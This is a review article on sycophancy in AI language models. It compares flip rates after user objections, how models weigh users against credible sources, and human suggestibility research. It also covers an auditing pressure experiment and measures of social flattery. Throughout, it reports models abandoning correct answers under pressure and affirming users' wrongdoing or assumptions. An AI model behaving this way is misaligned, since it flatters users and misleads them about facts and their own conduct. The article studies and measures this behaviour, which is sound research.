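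The rankings are more reliable than the exact scores. Every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on questions written by GPT-5.4-mini than on those written by Gemini 3 Flash, so Claude Fable 5's score of 1 does not mean that users never influence it. The Pander Score also has no third-party condition, so it can't show whether a model would change its answer as much if the claim came from someone other than the user. Botas and colleagues acknowledge that a model could score well by never changing its answers, even when given good evidence.

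### Less sycophancy can mean less correction

Shapira and colleagues looked for this kind of rigidity by comparing how often models followed the user and how often they followed a credible source. Half the questions were ones the model had first answered correctly, and half were ones it had answered incorrectly. The added claim was wrong when the model's first answer was correct and right when it was incorrect, so changing the answer would sometimes improve it.

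Claude Opus 5 followed the user 21 percent of the time and the credible source 27 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the user 78 percent of the time and the source 98 percent. Opus 5 looks much better on a test of sycophancy, but it accepted at most about 54 percent of the correct answers that credible sources offered. Sonnet 5 must have adopted at least 96 percent of the sources' wrong answers.

Sonnet 5 nevertheless distinguished more sharply between the credible source and the user. Its odds of adopting the claim were about 14 times higher when the claim came from the credible source, compared with 1.4 times for Opus 5. An ideal model would resist unsupported claims as Opus 5 does and accept credible ones as Sonnet 5 does.

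Differences between models may reflect how readily each one changes its first answers, so Shapira and colleagues also changed the behaviour of individual models. They used instructions that warned only about agreeing with users and, in the open models, adjusted the internal activity directly. The models then agreed with users less and also followed credible sources less, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 in the four frontier models and 0.90 in two open ones). An instruction against being overly agreeable also cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a set of trivia questions from 62.4 to 37.2 percent, although those questions contained no user opinions.

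To see whether the two behaviours share a mechanism, Shapira and colleagues then set 1,000 of the billions of weights in each open model to zero. They chose the weights using only examples in which the model had given way to a user. In Llama-3.1-8B, the change cut the rate of giving way on new questions from 57.4 to 37.5 percent and left most other abilities nearly intact. But it also cut the influence of correct claims from reliable sources by about half, measured in log-odds, while the influence of users' wrong claims fell by only about a third. In Qwen2.5-7B, the influence of the correct claims fell less than that of the wrong ones.

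When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, 30 to 39 percent of the chosen weights were the same. Selecting weights for factual recall produced an overlap of about 1 percent. Following users and accepting corrections therefore depend partly on the same weights. Removing the chosen weights did not consistently reduce excessive praise or validation of users' personal views, so these findings apply to factual claims, not to everything people call sycophancy.

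Training methods show a similar trade-off. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that models trained on examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4 to 46.7 percent of users' correct suggestions after answering incorrectly. Models trained with a method that rewarded better reasoning accepted 64.8 to 79.6 percent, and this method also reduced sycophancy.

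Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small models to keep correct answers under pressure and then gave them reference notes that corrected their wrong answers. The training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 combinations of model and question set, but in nine of those 12 the models became less likely to accept at least one form of the evidence. In the worst case, Llama-3.1-8B yielded 33 percentage points less often on a fact-checking test but corrected itself 54 points less often after reading a note. On questions about little-known people and things, the same kind of training made this model less likely to yield to pressure and more likely to accept corrections. Training models to do both still failed to improve both behaviours in seven of the 16 combinations.

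Atwell and colleagues tried to remove the user's extra influence more selectively. They trained Llama 3.2 1B on probabilities that agreed with Bayes' rule, with the same target whether the opinion was attributed to no one, a third party or the user. With one answer per question, the user's extra influence fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the influence of a third party's unsupported opinion rose from about zero to 0.66.

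## Objections after an answer has been given

The nearest human counterpart to asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" comes from research on police interviews. Gisli Gudjonsson developed the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scales to measure how readily people give way under questioning. *Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale* (Hein, Scheuble and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. An interviewer reads out a short story, such as one about a woman who is robbed of her handbag on holiday in Spain. The participant recalls as much of it as possible and then answers 20 questions. Fifteen of the questions are misleading. Ten of these suggest a detail that was not in the story, and five offer two alternatives that are both wrong. The interviewer then says "You have made a number of errors", however well the participant has done, and asks all 20 questions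 again.

A sample of 157 people from the British general population changed an average of 2.9 of their 20 answers, or about 15 percent. A Japanese sample of 442 people, who took an online version with a different story, changed 5.3, or about 27 percent. The averages in five student samples ranged from 1.8 to 4.4. The criticism also made people easier to mislead. On average, British participants accepted 4.6 of the 15 misleading questions in the first round and 5.6 in the second, while Japanese participants accepted 3.2 and then 6.6.

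Changing an answer is more reasonable in a memory interview than in a quiz. The participant has heard the story once and has nothing else to go on, while the interviewer has the text. The interviewer's criticism is also usually true, since the average British participant had already accepted four or five false suggestions. But the interviewer doesn't say which answers are wrong, so a participant who believes the criticism should reconsider the answers they were least sure of. Changing three out of 20 is not excessive. In a quiz, people can check an answer against other things they know, and the objection usually concerns one particular answer.

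The score also counts changes both from right to wrong and from wrong to right, including any that would have happened if the question had been asked again without criticism. So it can't be compared directly with the rate at which a model gives up right answers.

Gudjonsson attributes the changes people make after criticism more to social pressure than to doubts about memory. *How do omission and commission errors of trait memory distrust relate to …* (Gudjonsson, Giostra and Vagni, 2026) cites the first study that used the scale, in which people with less confidence in their answers accepted more misleading suggestions but did not change significantly more answers after the criticism. The newer results, from 229 Italians, are less clear, because people who described themselves as compliant changed slightly more answers (a correlation of 0.17), but so did people who complained of a poor memory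 (0.21). These correlations compare people with one another, so they don't show whether each person gave up their least certain answers first, as a reasonable listener would.

### Flip rates from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, the FlipFlop experiment by Laban and colleagues challenged ten models' answers by asking only "Are you sure?" The models changed 46 percent of their answers, averaged over seven tasks, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026). *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a rate of 58 percent for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on algebra problems and medical questions.

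In SycEval, the objection favoured a wrong answer when the model's first answer was right, and the right answer when the first was wrong. Models changed their answers in 58.19 percent of cases; 43.52 points of this were changes from wrong to right, and 14.66 were from right to wrong. Three quarters of what SycEval counts as sycophancy therefore improved the answer. Gemini had the highest overall rate of change, 62.5 percent, but the lowest rate of changes from right to wrong, 9.3 percent, compared with 18.3 percent for Claude Sonnet.

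The 14.66 percent is a share of all cases, including those in which the first answer was wrong, so it doesn't measure how often the models gave up a right answer either. If half of the first answers had been right, the models would have abandoned 29 percent of those right answers.

Developers have since replaced all of these models. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.3. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning, the written working a model can do before it replies. After each first answer, a scripted user insisted three times on a different answer or position. On questions with a known answer, the user was always wrong.

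| Type of question | Model ended up endorsing the user's answer |
|---|---|
| Established facts | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzles where one clue refutes the user | 6.4% |
| Logic puzzles where 4 to 16 clues are needed | 29.7% |
| Exact values for quantities nobody can know | 8.0% |
| Contested political questions | 13.1% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

The puzzles came in pairs that shared the same clues and differed only in the question, so the higher concession rate on the harder ones reflects how much work it takes to see that the user is wrong. When refuting the user took 12 or 16 clues, models conceded 48 percent of the time. Most of these concessions came from models that did not know the answer. On the harder puzzles, models conceded in 3.5 percent of conversations when they could reliably solve the puzzle and in 35.5 percent when they could almost never solve it.

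Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues then retested Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna at their maximum reasoning settings. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate on the harder puzzles rose from 24 to 98 percent, and neither model adopted a wrong answer in any of the nearly 1,200 conversations about puzzles and equations. However, the test would not have penalized a model for ignoring every user, because the user never offered a correct answer to a model that had made a mistake.

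What the user says also affects whether a model changes its answer. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed the same conversations with and without the user's objection in eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They needed the version without an objection because models sometimes change an answer when simply asked again. On the longer problems in their arithmetic test, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so up to 26 percent of the time.

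On moral questions, GPT-5 mini's rate of changing its verdict rose by 38.1 percentage points when the user asserted the opposite verdict, but by only 4.7 when the user just questioned it. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points, respectively. Across ten of the models, the average correlation between the rankings for the two kinds of objection was about zero. A model that keeps its answer when told "I think you're wrong" may therefore change it when the user names a different answer, and vice versa.

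### Gap, push and flip

Even when the objection is always the same, the flip rate depends on how far the model initially favors its answer over the user's (which Yao and colleagues call the gap) and how much the user's claim shrinks that lead (the push). The model can switch to the user's answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap.

Suppose a base model gives A a probability of 60 percent and B 20 percent, a gap of log(60/20), or about 1.1. The assistant built from it gives A 97 percent and B 1 percent, a gap of about 4.6. A user then says "I think the answer is B", which shifts the gap toward B by 1.5 in the base model and 2.5 in the assistant. The base model now favours B by about 1.5 to 1, while the assistant still favours A by about 8 to 1. The user moved the assistant further, but a flip rate counts only the base model, because only it changed its answer.

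Yao and colleagues avoid this problem by sorting each model's right answers into five equal groups, from the smallest gap to the largest, and comparing models where their gaps are similar. A bare objection has no push because it names no alternative, so for bare objections they report how often a model abandons a right answer at each level of firmness.

### Base models and assistants

Yao and colleagues compared 13 models of 7 or 8 billion parameters from five families, including base models, intermediate stages of training and finished assistants. They conclude that deferring to a claim in the prompt and giving way after an objection have different origins.

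Even before they are trained as assistants, base models respond to who makes a claim. A professor's statement or the user's own opinion pushed them about one unit of log-odds further toward an option than a sentence that merely mentioned it. A claim from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time" had about the same effect as the mention. Yao and colleagues tested ten comparisons of speaker and wording on four sets of questions. In 196 of 200 cases, the finished assistant ranked the two claims in the same order as its base model. In three of the model families, later training mainly widened the differences, so that a professor or the user pushed the assistant two to four units further than the mention. Credibility can't fully explain the ranking, because a user who insisted on an answer generally had more influence than a professor.

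When the user objected without giving a reason ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right"), base models mostly kept their correct answers and abandoned almost none of the fifth they held most firmly. The finished assistants abandoned more than half of the correct answers they held most loosely and between 6 and 52 percent of those they held most firmly.

The behaviour was already present after the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Tülu 3 models gave way most at that stage and less after preference training, while OLMo 2 models gave way more after every stage. Preference training is therefore not the only source of the behaviour. *Don't Blame The Preferences* likewise found that most of the sycophancy it measured was present before preference training.

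The contrast with base models is less certain. A base model has only learned to continue text, so it may repeat the letter it has just produced, which would look like firmness. Base models also held to their answers less on a set of questions with only two options. Yao and colleagues cite a study by Genadi and colleagues in which base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters gave up about half of their answers after a bare challenge.

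### Why equal readiness to switch is not weighing evidence

The clearest sign that assistants comply without weighing evidence is their response to objections that name another answer. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", the finished assistants switched to B on 61 to 100 percent of the questions they had answered correctly. OLMo 2 gave up all of its firmest answers, and the Llama and Mistral assistants gave up nearly all of theirs.

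On a question with two options, a listener is justified in switching to the user's answer only if the user is more likely to be right than the listener was. A listener who gives up an answer held with 99 percent confidence as readily as one held with 60 percent must therefore think the user is almost always right.

That excuse fails because the same sentence overturned only a few percent of the assistants' firmest answers when it appeared in the prompt, before they had answered. The user was no more reliable after the reply than before it. A user's objection may deserve more weight if they have read and rejected good reasons, but these replies were single letters and gave no reasons.

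A better defence is that the assistants' stated probabilities are too high. Their typical confidence was between 89 and 100 percent, well above their accuracy. If their more confident answers were no more likely to be right than their less confident ones, it would make sense to abandon both equally often. But Yao and colleagues cite Plaut and colleagues, who found that chat models' inflated probabilities still predict which answers are correct.

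When users objected, the Qwen2.5 assistant abandoned nearly all of its least firmly held answers but only about a quarter of its most firmly held ones. On the most firmly held answers, it resisted the user better than its base model did, so turning a base model into an assistant does not inevitably make it give in to objections.

### Right answers lost and wrong answers repaired

Objections can also lead a model to correct a mistake. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) measured how often Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B corrected wrong answers and abandoned right ones on trivia questions, after objections that named no alternative. Qwen changed 41.8 percent of its right answers to wrong ones, but only 12.5 percent of its wrong answers to right ones. For Llama, the figures were 43.1 and 14.0 percent.

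Aamir and Bin Adil warn that the two rates are not symmetric, because a model that changes its answer has many wrong answers to switch to but only one right one. A model that was wrong at first also probably didn't know the answer. The comparison therefore doesn't show that these models resist correction, though it does show that challenging everything they say would do harm.

How much harm depends on how often the model is right to begin with. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives the rule. If *a* is the share of first answers that are right, *k* the share of right answers the model abandons and *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects, the change in accuracy is

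(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*.

Objections raise accuracy when *a* is below *c* / (*c* + *k*), which is about 24 percent for the two small models. In an initial screening, these models answered 47 and 56 percent of the questions correctly. At those levels, objecting to every answer would lower their accuracy by roughly 13 and 18 percentage points, respectively.

Real users don't object to every answer, so a habit of giving way that is harmful in a test can be slightly useful with users who mostly question wrong answers. Suppose a model is right half the time and users question its wrong answers four times as often as its right ones. Only a fifth of the questioned answers are then right, which is below the break-even point, so even these two models would gain about 2 points on those answers.

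Lee's own experiment shows that the balance also depends on how much a model can write before it gives a second answer. Lee gave four small open models multiple-choice questions, told them "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and limited the length of their replies in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A 96-token reply has room for about 70 English words, and a 1,024-token reply for about 750.

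| Model and questions | Reply limit (tokens) | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, academic subjects | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, academic subjects | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, academic subjects | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, academic subjects | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, school science | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
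| Qwen3-4B, school science | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B, academic subjects | 256 | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B, academic subjects | 1,024 | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 |

When the models could give a full reply instead of a short one, they corrected far more of their mistakes, while the share of right answers they abandoned changed much less. The two gains for OLMo-2 are small enough to be due to chance. In the three Qwen comparisons, the objection looked useless or harmful with short replies but clearly helpful with full ones.

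The whole gain should not be credited to the objection, because each model gave its first answer as a single letter without any working and could reason only in its second reply. A neutral request to work through the problem might have corrected as many mistakes, but Lee used only the one challenge and did not test this. Changes that result from new reasoning are also not deference.

When the models could reason in full replies, Qwen3-4B still abandoned 11.3 percent of the right answers it had given with at least 90 percent confidence, and OLMo-2 abandoned 12.8 percent. The reply format can also make a large difference for OLMo-2. When Lee made its second reply begin with "The answer is (", it never changed an answer. Yao and colleagues also took a single-letter answer from an OLMo-2 assistant of the same size after nearly the same objection, but it gave up more than half of the right answers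 it had held with little confidence.

### Two flaws in a benchmark's wording

Fanous and colleagues reported that models in SycEval deferred to an objection more often when it came before the model's answer than when it came after. Gupta and colleagues found that the two kinds of objection also differed in whether they named an answer. An objection that comes first has to name one, because the model has not yet given an answer to object to. At the two weaker of SycEval's four levels of strength, an objection that comes afterwards only tells the model that it is wrong.

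Gupta and colleagues wrote the missing version, an objection that comes after the answer and names an alternative. Across three small models and two kinds of task, naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched it by 14 to 49 percentage points. Part of that increase is automatic, since a model is less likely to give an answer that nobody has mentioned. But when the objections before and after the answer both named an alternative, the effect of timing reversed in three of five comparisons, with Qwen3-4B the exception in both kinds of task. On multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.1-8B followed the user 33 percentage points less often when the objection came before its answer. The reversal agrees with Yao and colleagues' finding that the same sentence has more effect after a reply.

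The second flaw concerns an instruction included only to make grading easier, such as telling the model to reply with a letter. When Gupta and colleagues moved this instruction from the objection to the original question, Qwen2.5-3B abandoned 19.0 percentage points more of its correct answers, while Qwen3-4B abandoned 7.8 points fewer. The exact figures deserve little weight because the comparison used only 36 questions and the instruction's wording changed slightly when it moved. It matters more that the two models changed in opposite directions, because a benchmark with one fixed template could rank models by how they react to the formatting.

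Lee's results suggest one reason such instructions matter. SycEval's objections ended with a demand for a "CONCISE response", which may have discouraged models from rechecking their work when they needed to.

### How close current models come

After a bare objection, a reasonable listener would recheck the answer and keep it unless the check revealed a mistake or another answer had been nearly as likely. If the user named an alternative, the listener would move toward it according to how reliable the user was, and would still give up weak answers more readily than strong ones. Emotional appeals and repetition would add little. Yao and colleagues call for similar properties in their discussion of pushback: keeping firm answers after a bare objection, ranking credible sources above discredited ones, and responding less when the first answer was firmer. Each property appeared in some of their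 13 models, but no model had all three.

The newer models that Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested come closer. They kept their answers on factual questions and on puzzles they could solve, and gave way mainly where they had no good answer. Emotional appeals and bad arguments worked slightly less well than plain repetition, and 84 percent of the final concessions began with the user's first objection. Deferring to a confident user on a puzzle the model can't solve can be sensible if such users are often right. The 77 percent concession rate on personal choices is harder to judge because users know more about their own lives than a model does, but the rate ranged from 39 percent for Grok 4.3 to 99.5 percent for Gemini 3 Flash on the same questions.

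*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six older models with a user's wrong suggestion in the prompt. Step-by-step reasoning made five of them less likely to abandon a right answer, but it raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of doing so from 8.1 to 17.2 percent. All six followed the user more often on questions they had got wrong on their own, as a reasonable listener would.

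On Huang and Zhang's arithmetic problems, two models from one developer responded to objections very differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 normally showed its working in 15 percent of replies, but after most kinds of objection it did so in 70 to 91 percent, and the great majority of those replies ended with the right answer. When a user asserted the opposite answer, it was 51 percentage points more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually switched without recalculating and was 16.5 points more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one. A flip rate doesn't distinguish switches that correct an answer from switches that introduce an error.

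On the moral questions, an objection's effect was nearly 40 points larger where a model's own answers had been divided than where they had all agreed. That is roughly the right pattern, though Claude Sonnet 5 also changed its consistent verdicts 17.5 points more often when a user stated the opposite opinion. Claude Opus 5 did not shift even where its own answers had been divided. If those verdicts were close to evenly split, another person's opinion should sometimes have changed them, so Opus 5 may have given the user too little weight.

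## People and models compared on the same material

When researchers compare models with people, the human figures, such as Asch's 32 percent, usually come from people who answered different questions under different conditions. Two studies from 2026, both of which tested Llama 3.3 70B, instead gave models tasks that people had already done. In one, most models followed other people's opinions more closely than people did, while in the other, a model took less account of a partner than people did.

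### Opinions in a social network

In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) reran an online experiment with 12 open models in place of 341 of its human participants. Each participant had rated how strongly they believed three political statements, from 0 to 4, and could change their ratings after seeing other people's. The researchers gave each model a participant's demographic details and personality scores, told it to answer as that person, and showed it the opinions that person had seen.

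The study measured social influence as the correlation between how far a first rating was from the average of the others' ratings and how far that rating then changed. The correlation was about 0.32 for people. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, at 0.34 to 0.55, and the difference was statistically significant for eight of them. The exception, Qwen3-4B, had a correlation of −0.02.

The measure probably exaggerates the influence, because the first rating enters both quantities. Suppose someone picks two ratings at random, ignoring everyone else. If the first is low, the others' average will probably be higher, and so will the second rating. This person's correlation would be at least 0.5 if their ratings varied about as much as other people's. People's ratings contain some randomness too, but Proma and colleagues used a setting that makes models' answers more varied than usual. The models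 did have their first rating in view, which should have limited the problem. Without a run that left out the other people's opinions, we can't tell how much of the correlation is due to influence.

The prompt also included a request for a rationale "explaining your update", which suggests that the rating should change. Because the models were playing people of a certain age and personality, their answers are predictions of how such people would respond to disagreement. The models may respond differently to a user who disagrees with them.

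### Compromise between partners

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) used a game about risk. Each player chose one of nine positions along a path. Positions further along offered a larger reward but carried a greater risk of attack by a predator, which meant a fixed loss. Players learned the game alone and then played 60 rounds in pairs. In each round, both partners chose a position, and they split equally the reward or loss at the midpoint between their choices.

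Okada and colleagues compared 764 people with 800 agents, all copies of Llama 3.3 70B with risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking personas. Both people and agents moved toward their partners. A player who cared only about keeping the pair's midpoint at their own preferred position would have moved away.

People and agents moved toward their partners in different ways. Okada and colleagues used the players' choices to estimate how much weight each player gave to the partner's payoff. The average weight was 0.34 for people and 0.21 for agents, and 42 percent of the agents had a weight of zero or less. People also moved more when they were further from their partner, and they responded to the partner's latest move. The agents' response to distance was about a fifth as strong, and they showed no detectable response to the latest move. Agents were more likely to compromise when it increased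 their own rewards, so some of them may have ended up near their partner without giving way.

These weights measure concern for a partner's payoff, so they can't be compared with the weight of advice. The game is closer to a negotiation than to a disagreement about facts. Still, a model can be less accommodating than people in one setting, as in this game, and more accommodating in another. In the experiment on political beliefs, Llama 3.3 70B had an influence score of 0.44, well above the human figure. The results may differ because the political task put other people's opinions and reasons into the prompt, while a partner in the game only made moves. The personas may also have mattered, since an agent instructed to seek risk has a reason to keep doing so whatever its partner does.

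### An auditor under pressure

Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, tested models in auditing, a profession with written rules about whose opinion counts. A model played a senior associate at an audit firm and estimated how much a manufacturer should hold in reserve, for example against customers who fail to pay. In one case, the manufacturer's management had recorded $850,000, while the audit team's calculation pointed to about $1.95 million. After giving its estimate, the model received a message, with no reason given, that someone considered the figure too high or too low and wanted it to reconsider.

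The objector was the partner in charge of the audit, a fellow associate, a reviewer from another audit firm or the client's chief financial officer (CFO). Wang tested eight models, some at several levels of reasoning, for twelve settings in all. The table shows how far the estimates moved in six of them, as a percentage of the gap between management's figure and the audit team's. It subtracts the movement that followed a neutral request to confirm the estimate, so a negative number means the objection moved the estimate less than that request did. In the case above, 10 percent would be $110,000.

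| Model | Partner | Fellow associate | Outside reviewer | Client's CFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning | 1.4 | −2.8 | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| GPT-6 Sol, high reasoning | 10.1 | 6.0 | 7.1 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 0.3 | −1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.1 | 9.2 | 12.3 | 5.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning on | 66.9 | 32.4 | 56.5 | 35.7 |

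The partner's objection had a significant effect in nine of the twelve settings, and the associate's and the outside reviewer's each had one in seven. The CFO's objection was much less effective. When the CFO called the estimate too high, pushing it toward management's own figure, the GPT-6 models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never lowered it. Haiku 5.5 lowered it in about a third of trials and Qwen3.8-27B in about a quarter.

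The GPT-6 models and Opus 5.5 almost never lowered an estimate for anyone, including the partner, so this firmness had little to do with the CFO. When they changed an estimate, they raised it, usually back to the audit team's figure, which was already in the file. Sonnet 5.5 is more informative because it often lowered its estimate for the partner but never for the CFO.

Wang did not test why the client's pressure failed, but the results for the outside reviewer rule out simple loyalty to the models' own firm. Loyal models should have resisted the reviewer too, yet the reviewer did not have significantly less effect than the fellow associate in any setting. Wang concludes that the models distinguish people with a stake in the result from people without one. That would be sound reasoning, because a CFO who wants a small reserve will call the auditor's figure too high whether it is right or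 wrong. The objection therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and deserves almost no weight. Auditing standards lead to the same result, since they do not count a client's unsupported opinion as evidence.

The models may also have learned the professional rule without weighing anyone's motives. One sign is their response when the CFO said the estimate was too low. That claim runs against the client's interest, so a listener who was thinking about motives should have taken it more seriously. Gemma with reasoning on accepted it every time, and four other settings did so in a fifth to a quarter of trials, but the rest hardly changed their answers. The comparison with the reviewer doesn't settle whether the models weighed motives either, because the reviewer was an auditor and the CFO was not.

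Human auditors show a different pattern in the experiments that Wang cites. An instruction from a superior made them more willing to sign off on misstated accounts, pressure from peers had no significant effect, and pressure from clients led them to propose smaller corrections. The models yielded to peers and mostly resisted the client. But no human auditors did Wang's task. In the older experiments, all the pressure was toward leniency, and the peer pressure came from what colleagues seemed to expect, whereas in Wang's task a fellow associate asked for a change directly. Some newer studies have found that intimidation by a client makes auditors more sceptical.

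Wang added a career hint to some of the messages, in which the partner mentioned an upcoming promotion round or the CFO mentioned a job that the company would soon advertise. People who write rules on auditors' independence assume that such hints make auditors more compliant. The models moved less after a hint than after an irrelevant remark of similar length, and they often described the hint as a threat to their independence. Both hints also praised the model's work, which may explain part of the reduction, because a message containing only praise had reduced movement in an earlier version of the test.

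### How often models take the user's side

In all of these experiments, a model gives an answer and then keeps or changes it. Requests for personal advice often involve no earlier answer to keep or change. For example, when someone describes a quarrel with their sister, the model can tell them that they behaved well or that they didn't.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, measured how often 11 models affirmed what a user had done or planned to do. The models included GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Another language model judged most of the replies.

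| Material | People who affirmed | Models that affirmed (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for personal advice | 39% | 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful or irresponsible acts | not measured | 47% |

The study's best-known result is that models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, but that figure is a difference in percentage points. On the requests for advice, people affirmed 39 percent of the time and models 87 percent, which is 48 points higher and more than twice the human rate. A relative increase of 49 percent would have put the models at only 58 percent.

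Both rates count only replies that clearly approved or clearly disapproved, which leaves out about two thirds of the human replies and, depending on the model, 57 to 86 percent of the model replies. Counts in the preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* allow a comparison across all replies. People clearly approved in 12 percent of their replies and the average model in 25 percent, though Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B approved about as often as people. People clearly disapproved in 19 percent of their replies and models in only 3 percent. The models' rare disapproval therefore contributes at least as much to the gap as their frequent approval.

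The way the researchers selected the Reddit posts guaranteed a human figure of zero, so that figure doesn't measure how often people side with the poster. The posts come from a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers kept only posts whose top comment said yes, then treated that comment as the human answer. A single reader who disagreed with the top comment on one post in five would have scored 20 percent. Random guessing would have scored 50 percent, almost the same as the models, so their 51 percent could reflect either a bias toward the user or poor judgment about who was at fault. The researchers report that their conclusion held when they used paid crowdworkers' judgments as the baseline instead. It would also help to know how often the same models blame people whom the forum had cleared.

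### The four measures in ELEPHANT

A reply can flatter someone without approving of what they did. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, built the ELEPHANT test around the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the image of themselves that people try to maintain in front of others. They count a model as socially sycophantic when it protects the user's face more than it should. The first version had five measures, and the current one has four, which are validation, indirectness, framing and moral sycophancy (Klem and Peters, 2026, *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*).

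The first three have human rates from 2025, when Cheng and colleagues compared eight models with people on the same 3,027 requests for advice.

| Measure | What the reply does | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Reassures the user or affirms their feelings | 22% | 76% |
| Indirectness | Hedges or softens its guidance | 20% | 87% |
| Framing | Accepts the user's assumptions without question | 60% | 90% |

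None of these is always a fault. A person who has just lost a job may need reassurance, and people accepted the user's framing more often than not. In an example from Cheng and colleagues where a challenge would help, a longboarder who has had several bad falls and nearly been hit by a car asks how to become more fearless. A person replied that fear is a good ally, while GPT-4o offered strategies for overcoming it. Length may also explain part of the gap in validation and indirectness, because a long reply has more room for a kind word or a hedge, and one may be enough for the reply to be counted as validating or indirect.

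A tester can measure moral sycophancy without a human baseline by giving the model two accounts of the same conflict, one from each side, and checking whether it clears both writers. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. A model that tells both of them they did nothing wrong has probably sided with whoever was asking, although sometimes neither person is at fault, and the model can answer only that the writer was or wasn't in the wrong.

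Klem and Peters found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both sides in 82.3 percent of pairs through the developer API, but in only 43 percent on the public chat site. But across the four models they tested, social sycophancy was usually higher on the public sites. Most comparisons with people use the API, so they may miss some of the flattery that ordinary users receive.

### Are anonymous commenters a fair baseline?

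Nearly all the human advice in these comparisons comes from Reddit. Professional columnists wrote the replies to only 39 of the 3,027 requests, and most of the other replies are the comments that users voted highest. A stranger on a forum has no friendship to protect and may win votes by being blunt. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) object in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* that the norm on Reddit is to be argumentative. If friends or paid advisers are gentler than Reddit users, the gap between models and people in general is smaller than these studies suggest.

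The gap may also reflect different moral views. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* that a model can find no fault with someone whom people condemn because it judges the act differently, without being sycophantic. They therefore compared each of seven models with itself, presenting the same Reddit posts once with a request to comment on the narrator's actions and once as a message from the user.

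The models' moral views differed even when the narrator was not the user. Qwen2.5-7B judged the narrator to be in the wrong in 58 percent of posts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94 percent. But all seven models became more lenient when the narrator was the user. They withheld between 27.7 percent (Claude) and 46.3 percent (Llama 3.3 70B) of the criticisms they had made of the same act by a third party. The reverse was rare. Llama criticised the user in 4 percent of the cases where it had cleared a third-party narrator, and Claude never did. Telling Gemini 2.5 Flash about the user's recent mood raised its rate of sycophancy by 17 to 25 percentage points.

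This design rules out moral disagreement as an explanation, but it has no human comparison. People also soften their criticism when the person they are judging is present, and more so when that person is upset. Only the version about a narrator included an explicit request to comment on the actions, so some criticism may be missing because nobody clearly asked for it.

Maier and colleagues compared people and a model as advisers on the same decision. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and had to decide in advance how much of any winnings to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it in a live text chat with another participant, and a third group decided without advice. The human and model advisers had similar instructions.

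Participants rated the model 0.63 standard deviations more sycophantic than the human advisers, meaning that its advice agreed more with their initial plan and reassured them more about it. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person advised by the model would give a higher rating than one advised by a human about two times in three. In an automated analysis of the chats, the model affirmed the participant's choice in 87 percent of conversations, and human advisers did so in 47 percent. That analysis counted implicit affirmation, which human annotators in the *Science* study had found hard to tell apart from neutral replies, so the participants' own ratings are stronger evidence.

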